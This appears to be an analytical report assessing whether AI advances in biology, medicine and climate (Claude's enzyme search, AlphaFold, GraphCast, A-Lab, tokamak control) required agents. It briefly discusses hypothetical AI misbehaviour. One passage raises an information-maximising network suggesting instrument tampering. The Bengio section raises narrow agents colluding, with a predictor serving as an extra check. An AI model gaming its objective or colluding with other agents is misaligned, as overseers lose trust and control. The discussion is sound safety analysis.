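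Anthropic has made the boldest claim for agents in biology. Its *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that Claude discovered the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes.

The company's biologists asked agents running Claude Mythos 5 to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search through 1.9 billion protein clusters that ran for 21.5 hours without human input. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. The agents scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to review.

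The agents made the discovery while looking for something else. Their brief was to find unknown partner genes beside the enzymes, and it did not mention repeated DNA, according to SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*. One agent sent another to examine a stretch of DNA next to an unusual group of these enzymes, in viruses that infect bacteria. The second agent read the DNA letter by letter and found a short sequence that recurred at regular intervals. Before reporting the find to people, it measured the pattern and checked whether any known system or published paper already matched it.

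This is the clearest case here of an agent's choices affecting the result. A program that only scored partner genes would have missed the repeats. A program written to find CRISPR might have needed adjusting, because the gaps between these repeats are 120 to 220 letters long, compared with about 30 in CRISPR. But a biologist who read the same stretch could have noticed the repeats, just as people first noticed CRISPR as an odd repeat.

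Anthropic's scientists then found in laboratory tests that the virus turns the repeated DNA into a set of distinct short RNAs. Constantin reports that they had not yet shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on those RNAs. Earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, but Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and an additional protein, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the finding "preliminary" but told the UN Security Council that it might lead to a new way of editing genes. When Anthropic announced the finding, nobody knew what the system did, so it was at most a candidate for a tool that might help to make a treatment.

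Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he had first found these enzymes in 2022 and that he and his colleagues had been studying them since. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* relays his account from The New York Times. He said his group had identified the associated RNAs more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, using the same experimental data that Anthropic said its agents had found for themselves. He had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a manuscript about the enzymes to Claude, and he worried that Anthropic had used them to train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them.

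Outsiders cannot tell where the idea came from, but neither version of events shows that the discovery needed agents. If Claude drew on Mestre's unpublished work, the agents found less than Anthropic claimed. If it did not, a human team had still found the enzymes and their RNAs first, although Mestre's account does not make clear whether the team had also recognised the extra protein. Amodei himself said that a group at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system. The agents' main contribution was probably speed, as Anthropic says the search would have taken an expert weeks or months.

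The table gives a judgement on each case.

| Case | Was it an agent? | What its choices probably added | Furthest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | No | Nothing | Accurate structures, with indirect benefits for patients |
| Halicin | No | Nothing | Infections cleared in mice |
| MASAI | No | Nothing | Randomised trial of about 106,000 women |
| Rentosertib | No, though its models searched for high scores | Little, since chemists chose what to make | Trial of 71 patients |
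| AI co-scientist | Partly, since people took all the physical actions | Faster sorting of ideas | Effects on cells; a match with unpublished work |
| Robin | Yes, with people doing the bench work | Follow-up experiments based on results | Effects on cells |
| Claude's enzyme search | Yes | Speed, and a lead outside the brief | Short RNAs detected; enzyme activity not shown |

The results that have reached patients all came from non-agentic systems, which supports Bengio's view. But the comparison is unfair to agents because they are newer. MASAI began enrolling women in 2021, four years before Google announced its co-scientist, and a discovery made by an agent in 2025 would hardly have had time to complete a large trial.

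### Choosing an experiment from predictions

Bengio's argument is about what science requires, as well as what has happened so far. Bengio and colleagues describe research as a cycle in which a Scientist AI assigns probabilities to rival theories and suggests experiments, people carry them out, and the results go into the data for the next round. The system prefers experiments with a high expected information gain, which is the amount by which the result should reduce uncertainty about the theories:

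information gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after seeing the result

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits. It is the sum of −p × log₂ p over all the theories, where p is the probability of each one. Entropy is one bit when two theories are equally probable and no others are possible, and zero when one theory is certain.

Suppose a new compound kills bacteria and there are three possible explanations. There is a 50% chance that it breaks the cell wall, a 25% chance that it stops the bacteria making proteins and a 25% chance that it damages their DNA. The entropy is 1.5 bits. The laboratory can afford one of three experiments:

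- A microscope test for broken walls gives the right answer 90% of the time. On average, it leaves 0.97 bits of uncertainty, so the gain is 0.53 bits.
- A chemical test shows without error whether the bacteria have stopped making proteins. It leaves 0.69 bits on average, so the gain is 0.81 bits.
- A growth test is equally likely to come out either way under all three explanations. Its gain is zero, although nobody can predict its result.

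The chemical test is the best choice even though it checks one of the less likely explanations. The calculation needs only predictions of what each explanation implies and one line of code to pick the largest number, and no part of it has a goal that favors one explanation.

Real laboratories have far too many possible experiments to list, so Bengio and colleagues would train a network, entirely on a computer, to propose informative ones more often. The system would invent an experiment, assume that one of its theories is true, and predict the result. Many such examples would teach a second network to estimate how much information an experiment would provide. A guardrail would block dangerous or unethical proposals.

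The method is sound for telling known theories apart, and statisticians have long used versions of it. But a network that scores well for producing information could suggest tampering with the instruments. Bengio and colleagues would rule out such experiments in advance. A more basic problem is that the calculation covers only theories already on the list. Nobody searching for new enzymes had a theory about repeated DNA, so no experiment to test one would have ranked first. A predictor might still have helped, because repeats make DNA unusually easy to predict, and a short program could flag every stretch where a model's predictions were suspiciously good. But somebody would have had to think of writing that program, whereas Anthropic's agents looked without being told to.

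### What agents save, and what they cannot hurry

Supporters of agents can accept all this and reply that people are too slow to run thousands of cycles. Gwern's argument that agents learn more by choosing their own data depends on many rounds of choice. *Anthropic says Claude can run science experiments now* (Buntz, 2026) reports a similar argument from Zubair Jandali, who leads Anthropic's sales of Claude to the healthcare and life sciences industries. He said in June 2026 that the cycle stalls between experiments at the bench and analysis at a keyboard. Jandali was launching a product, but researchers who have waited weeks for a colleague to analyse a dataset will recognise the problem.

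The share of time an agent saves depends on how long the experiment takes. If each cycle needs ten days at the bench and four days of analysis and planning, an agent that cuts those four days to an hour lets the laboratory run about 36 cycles a year instead of 26. If the experiment is a mouse study that lasts 90 days, the same agent shortens each cycle by only about 4%. Agents help most when the whole cycle takes place on a computer, as it did in the enzyme search.

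Protein design falls in between. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reports that Claude designed proteins to bind to 15 targets and succeeded with 14. This task has taken specialists weeks or months per target. Only 22–35% of the individual designs worked, so the results still depended on making and testing many proteins. These are the company's own figures, and binding to a target is an early step towards a drug.

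Robots may eventually take over more of the bench work, though they would still have to wait for cells to grow. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, said that using AI to automate bench work was in its "very early innings" and that real laboratory work would remain the final test in biology for some time, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*.

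Clinical trials take much longer. The trade group BIO found that from 2011 to 2020, successful drugs took an average of 10.5 years to get from their first human trial to US approval. If finding and preparing a candidate takes another four years, an AI that did this instantly would shorten the whole process by about 28%. An agent could speed up some of the rest by finding suitable patients or preparing documents, but it cannot make a disease progress faster. The software in MASAI scored mammograms quickly, but the researchers had to follow women for two years to count the interval cancers, and they published the result in 2026.

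Failure costs even more than waiting. BIO found that only 7.9% of drug programmes entering human trials went on to win approval, or about one in 13. Agents that produce candidates faster would lengthen the queue for trials without improving those odds. Doubling the success rate would halve the number of programmes needed for each approved drug, but doing so requires better predictions of what a molecule will do in people, whether or not an agent makes them. The evidence so far on whether AI improves the success rate is mixed. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the AI-discovered molecules that had finished trials. In the first phase, which mainly tests safety, between 80% and 90% had passed, well above the industry's usual rate. In the second phase, which begins to test whether a drug works, about 40% of a small sample had passed, roughly the same as for other drugs.

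## Whether advances on climate needed agents

Climate work is a harder test of Bengio's claim than medicine, because some of it involves running machines. In December 2025, Bengio cited better weather models and more efficient renewable energy systems as examples of AI already helping climate researchers. A weather model only has to predict, but an energy system also needs something to charge batteries and switch equipment on and off. There may therefore be different answers to whether the system was an agent, what its choices added and how firm the benefit is.

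### Forecasting from past weather

Conventional weather forecasts come from supercomputers that divide the atmosphere into cells and solve physical equations for how air, heat and moisture move between them. Google DeepMind's GraphCast instead learned from 39 years of reconstructed global weather (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022, *GraphCast*). Given the weather now and six hours ago, it predicts the weather six hours ahead. It then treats that prediction as the latest observation and predicts again, and 40 such steps make a ten-day forecast. This loop resembles a coding agent's, but each step changes only the input to the next.

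Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with the best single forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). GraphCast did better on 90% of 1,380 combinations of weather variable, altitude and lead time, and it predicted the paths of tropical cyclones more accurately from 18 hours to almost five days ahead. It produced a forecast in less than a minute on one specialised chip, while ECMWF's model needed about an hour on a supercomputer.

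GraphCast's forecasts become blurry at longer range because its training penalised the average squared error. Suppose a storm with winds of 30 metres per second will hit one of two towns, with equal odds, and leave the other calm. A forecast that picks one town has a total squared error of zero half the time and 1,800 the other half, or 900 on average. A forecast of 15 metres per second for both towns always has a total squared error of 450. Training favours the second forecast, although neither town will get winds of that speed.

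GenCast, a later DeepMind model, generates separate possible futures instead. It starts with random noise and refines it into a weather map for 12 hours ahead that is consistent with the two previous maps. Different noise produces a different future, so about half its forecasts would show the storm hitting each town. In *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) compared sets of 50 GenCast forecasts with ECMWF's sets of 50 for 2019. GenCast was significantly better on 97.2% of 1,320 measures. Each 15-day forecast took about eight minutes on one chip.

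ECMWF now runs its own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), alongside its physics model. A version that makes one forecast at a time entered regular service in February 2025, and one that makes 51 at a time followed in July. ECMWF (2025) reports that the July version beats physics models on many measures, by up to 20%, and uses about a thousandth of the energy. AIFS still needs the physics-based system to turn observations into the starting conditions for a forecast, and its grid squares are 31 kilometres wide, compared with nine for the physics model.

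A model that has learned only from data can also make physically impossible predictions. Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025), in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, found that an early version sometimes predicted negative rainfall, as well as too much drizzle and too little heavy rain. They added a final layer that sets negative values to zero, both in training and in use, which largely fixed the negative rainfall and excess drizzle.

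The learned models are not always more accurate than the physics models. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, checked wind forecasts from both ECMWF systems against measurements at 9,246 weather stations between July and November 2025. The physics model was substantially better at every range up to 15 days, though most of its advantage disappeared after a statistical correction for each system's systematic errors. The learned model's coarser grid may be partly responsible, since one 31-kilometre square can contain both a windy ridge and a sheltered valley. By contrast, *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) reports that the learned model's errors in wave height are about 10% lower than those of ECMWF's physics-based wave forecasts. All of these systems are predictors, so the progress in forecasting did not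 depend on agents.

### What a better forecast can do

Better forecasts help people adapt to a changing climate. *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) cites Google's Flood Hub, which predicts floods up to five days ahead and sends alerts in more than 80 countries. With five days' notice, a clinic beside a river can move its medicines upstairs. The forecast doesn't prevent the flood or change the amount of carbon dioxide in the air.

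A forecast reduces emissions only if somebody uses it to burn less fuel. A grid operator unsure of tomorrow's wind keeps gas plants on standby, and a more accurate forecast lets it keep fewer. Stern and colleagues cite a DeepMind estimate that machine learning could raise the economic value of wind power by 20% in this way. That figure measures money, and the emissions saved depend on which plants the operator would otherwise have run.

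### Predicted materials and a robot laboratory

Better batteries and solar cells need new materials. DeepMind's GNoME, announced in 2023, predicts whether a proposed crystal would be stable or would break down into other compounds. Software proposed crystals, many of them variations on known ones. A neural network estimated their energy, and conventional physics calculations checked the best candidates. DeepMind then trained the network further on the results. GNoME produced about 2.2 million structures, and DeepMind singled out some 380,000 of them as the most stable.

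A battery material must be stable, but it must also conduct well, survive years of charging and be cheap to make. The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed GNoME's list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. GNoME is a predictor inside a fixed search procedure, and so far it has mostly supplied candidate materials.

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, made materials as well as predicting them. Its software chose recipes by analogy with published ones, robots mixed and heated the powders, and another program identified the products from X-ray measurements. If a recipe failed, the software chose a different one. In 2023 the A-Lab's developers reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. They had selected the targets using data from DeepMind and a public database. The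 initial recipes produced 35 of the 41 compounds. The other six, about 15%, came from recipes the software chose after the initial ones failed.

Even that contribution is disputed. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded in 2024 that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They argued that in about two-thirds of the claimed successes, it had probably made known compounds whose atoms are arranged partly at random, and its software had misidentified them as the ordered structures it was looking for. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, accepted that a person could analyse the samples better but defended the project as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do. The criticism is damaging because the lab uses its analysis of each product to choose the next experiment. Errors in the analysis therefore lead it to choose experiments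 for the wrong reasons, and working faster only multiplies those errors.

### Controllers with one job

DeepMind's work on cooling Google's data centres comes close to a direct comparison between advice and action. In 2016 its neural networks recommended settings for pumps, fans and other equipment, and staff applied them. DeepMind reported a 40% cut in the energy used for cooling. In 2018 Google let a new version adjust the equipment itself. Every five minutes the system read thousands of sensors, predicted how much energy different settings would use and chose those that would use the least within its safety limits. A separate local system checked each instruction, and staff could take back control at any time.

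Google reported average savings of about 30% from the second version. The two percentages had different baselines, so they are not evidence that handing over control made the cooling less efficient. The results do show that prediction could deliver large savings while people still took the actions. Direct control mainly saved work for operators, who had found the recommendations too much effort to follow. At one change every five minutes, a person would have to make 288 changes a day, which is possible but tedious.

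People cannot do the same for a fusion reactor. A tokamak uses magnets to confine plasma, a gas hot enough for atomic nuclei to fuse. In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne reported that a neural network trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator had controlled the plasma in a real tokamak. The network adjusted the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. It held the plasma in several shapes and, in one experiment, kept two separate plasmas in the machine at once.

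Control at that speed has to be automatic, but it does not require a learned system, since engineers had controlled tokamaks with conventional software for decades. The network made control more flexible, because researchers could specify the plasma shape they wanted without designing a new set of controllers for it. No fusion plant supplies a grid yet, so this work has not reduced emissions.

Most definitions count both controllers as agents, since they choose actions to reach a goal. Plasma control is therefore a counterexample to the claim that no benefit needs agency. Bengio and colleagues do not make that claim. They write that narrow agents "might be operated safely" if their limited capabilities make the risk of losing control small enough. They would also confine each agent's affordances to its own job, such as driving a car or running a laboratory robot. The plasma controller fits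 this description well, since it acts by changing voltages and has no information about people, money or the internet.

However, Bengio and colleagues warn that narrow agents might collude, and they suggest using a Scientist AI as an extra check on what such agents do. A large predictor could probably check cooling instructions every five minutes but not coil voltages 10,000 times a second. Engineers would instead have to set fixed limits for the tokamak beforehand, as they do for other fast machinery.

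### What general agents have added

General agents have produced a few results that bear on energy use. AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's agent for writing and testing algorithms, found a better rule for assigning jobs to the computers in Google's data centres. Google said in May 2025 that the rule recovered an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources. The agent contributed by trying many versions of the code and building on those that scored well, but the rule Google put into service is short and readable, and it works without the agent.

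In a similar case in materials research that month, Microsoft announced that its researchers had used Discovery, a platform of research agents, to find a data-centre coolant free of PFAS, a group of very long-lasting chemicals. The company said the search took about 200 hours and that it had made the coolant within four months. This is Microsoft's own account of a prototype, and it does not show how much the agents' choices contributed compared with the predictions and simulations used to screen the candidates.

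Independently confirmed results are harder to find in climate modelling and grid operation. Grid operators have good reason to be slow, since a wrong action could cut off a city's power.

### Estimates of avoided emissions

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimated in 2025 that AI could cut carbon dioxide emissions by 1,400 million tonnes in 2035 (*AI and climate change*). Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) quotes the agency's figure of around 5% of energy-related emissions that year. The estimate assumes wide adoption of existing applications and leaves out any breakthroughs. In buildings with suitable equipment, for example, better control of heating and cooling can save about 10% of the energy.

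Stern and colleagues, who studied only three sectors, give a much larger estimate of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035. Their estimate is in carbon dioxide equivalent, which also counts other greenhouse gases.

| Sector | Estimated saving (billion tonnes a year) | What the AI does | What people must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 1.8 | Forecasts supply and demand, and manages batteries and car charging | Connect the equipment and let software control it |
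| Meat and dairy | 0.9–3.0 | Finds proteins with better taste and texture, and encourages people to buy them | Produce the substitutes cheaply and eat them |
| Cars and other light vehicles | 0.5–0.6 | Helps people share journeys, finds cheaper batteries and picks charging sites | Share vehicles and buy electric ones |

To get these figures, Stern and colleagues rated how affordable, attractive and accessible each technology would be in 2035, with and without AI. They then converted the ratings into market shares using the adoption curves of similar technologies. The ratings are judgements, and they matter most for food. At the top of the range, substitutes take 27–50% of the meat and dairy market, compared with 8–14% without AI, and provide more than half of the total saving.

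Neither estimate relies on general agents. Most of the savings come from predictors, such as programs that forecast wind power or spot methane leaks in satellite images, and from narrow controllers that run heating systems or charge batteries. The estimates therefore support Bengio's view that most of the climate benefit is available without general agents, though both are projections.

AI also uses electricity. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centres used 485 terawatt-hours for all purposes in 2025, about 70 (17%) more than in 2024, and will use about 950 in 2030. If every data centre matched AlphaEvolve's 0.7% gain and used all of it to cut electricity use, the saving would be about 3.4 terawatt-hours at 2025 levels of use.

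General agents could add a good deal to this demand. The IEA says tasks such as video generation and agentic work can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer. Answering all the world's conventional internet searches with simple AI responses would use less than four terawatt-hours a year. If one search in ten became an agentic task needing 1,000 times as much energy, those tasks alone could use almost 400 terawatt-hours a year. Efficiency is improving very quickly, so this figure is a warning about the possible scale of demand rather than a forecast.

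The IEA expects data centres to cause about 350 million tonnes of emissions in 2035, a quarter of the savings it thinks AI could make possible. If organisations achieved only a quarter of those savings, they would just offset the data centres' emissions. Companies are already building the data centres, but the IEA sees "no momentum" that would ensure wide adoption of the energy-saving uses. Rebound effects could also cancel some of the savings, for instance if self-driving cars drew passengers away from public transport. Stern and colleagues left these effects out of their estimate.

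The energy companies the IEA surveyed named a lack of digital skills as the biggest barrier to using more AI. General agents might help, for example by setting up a heating controller in a building where nobody knows how. They could not do so where the boiler has no digital controls or the data are unavailable, and open-data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption.

A lack of investment is a larger obstacle. Africa has about 60% of the world's best solar resources but received less than 2% of clean energy investment in 2023, according to Stern and colleagues. They suggest that AI could make lending cheaper by estimating project risks more accurately, which is another task for a predictor. They also argue that markets alone will not deliver the transition, and governments have to fund research and direct AI towards public needs.
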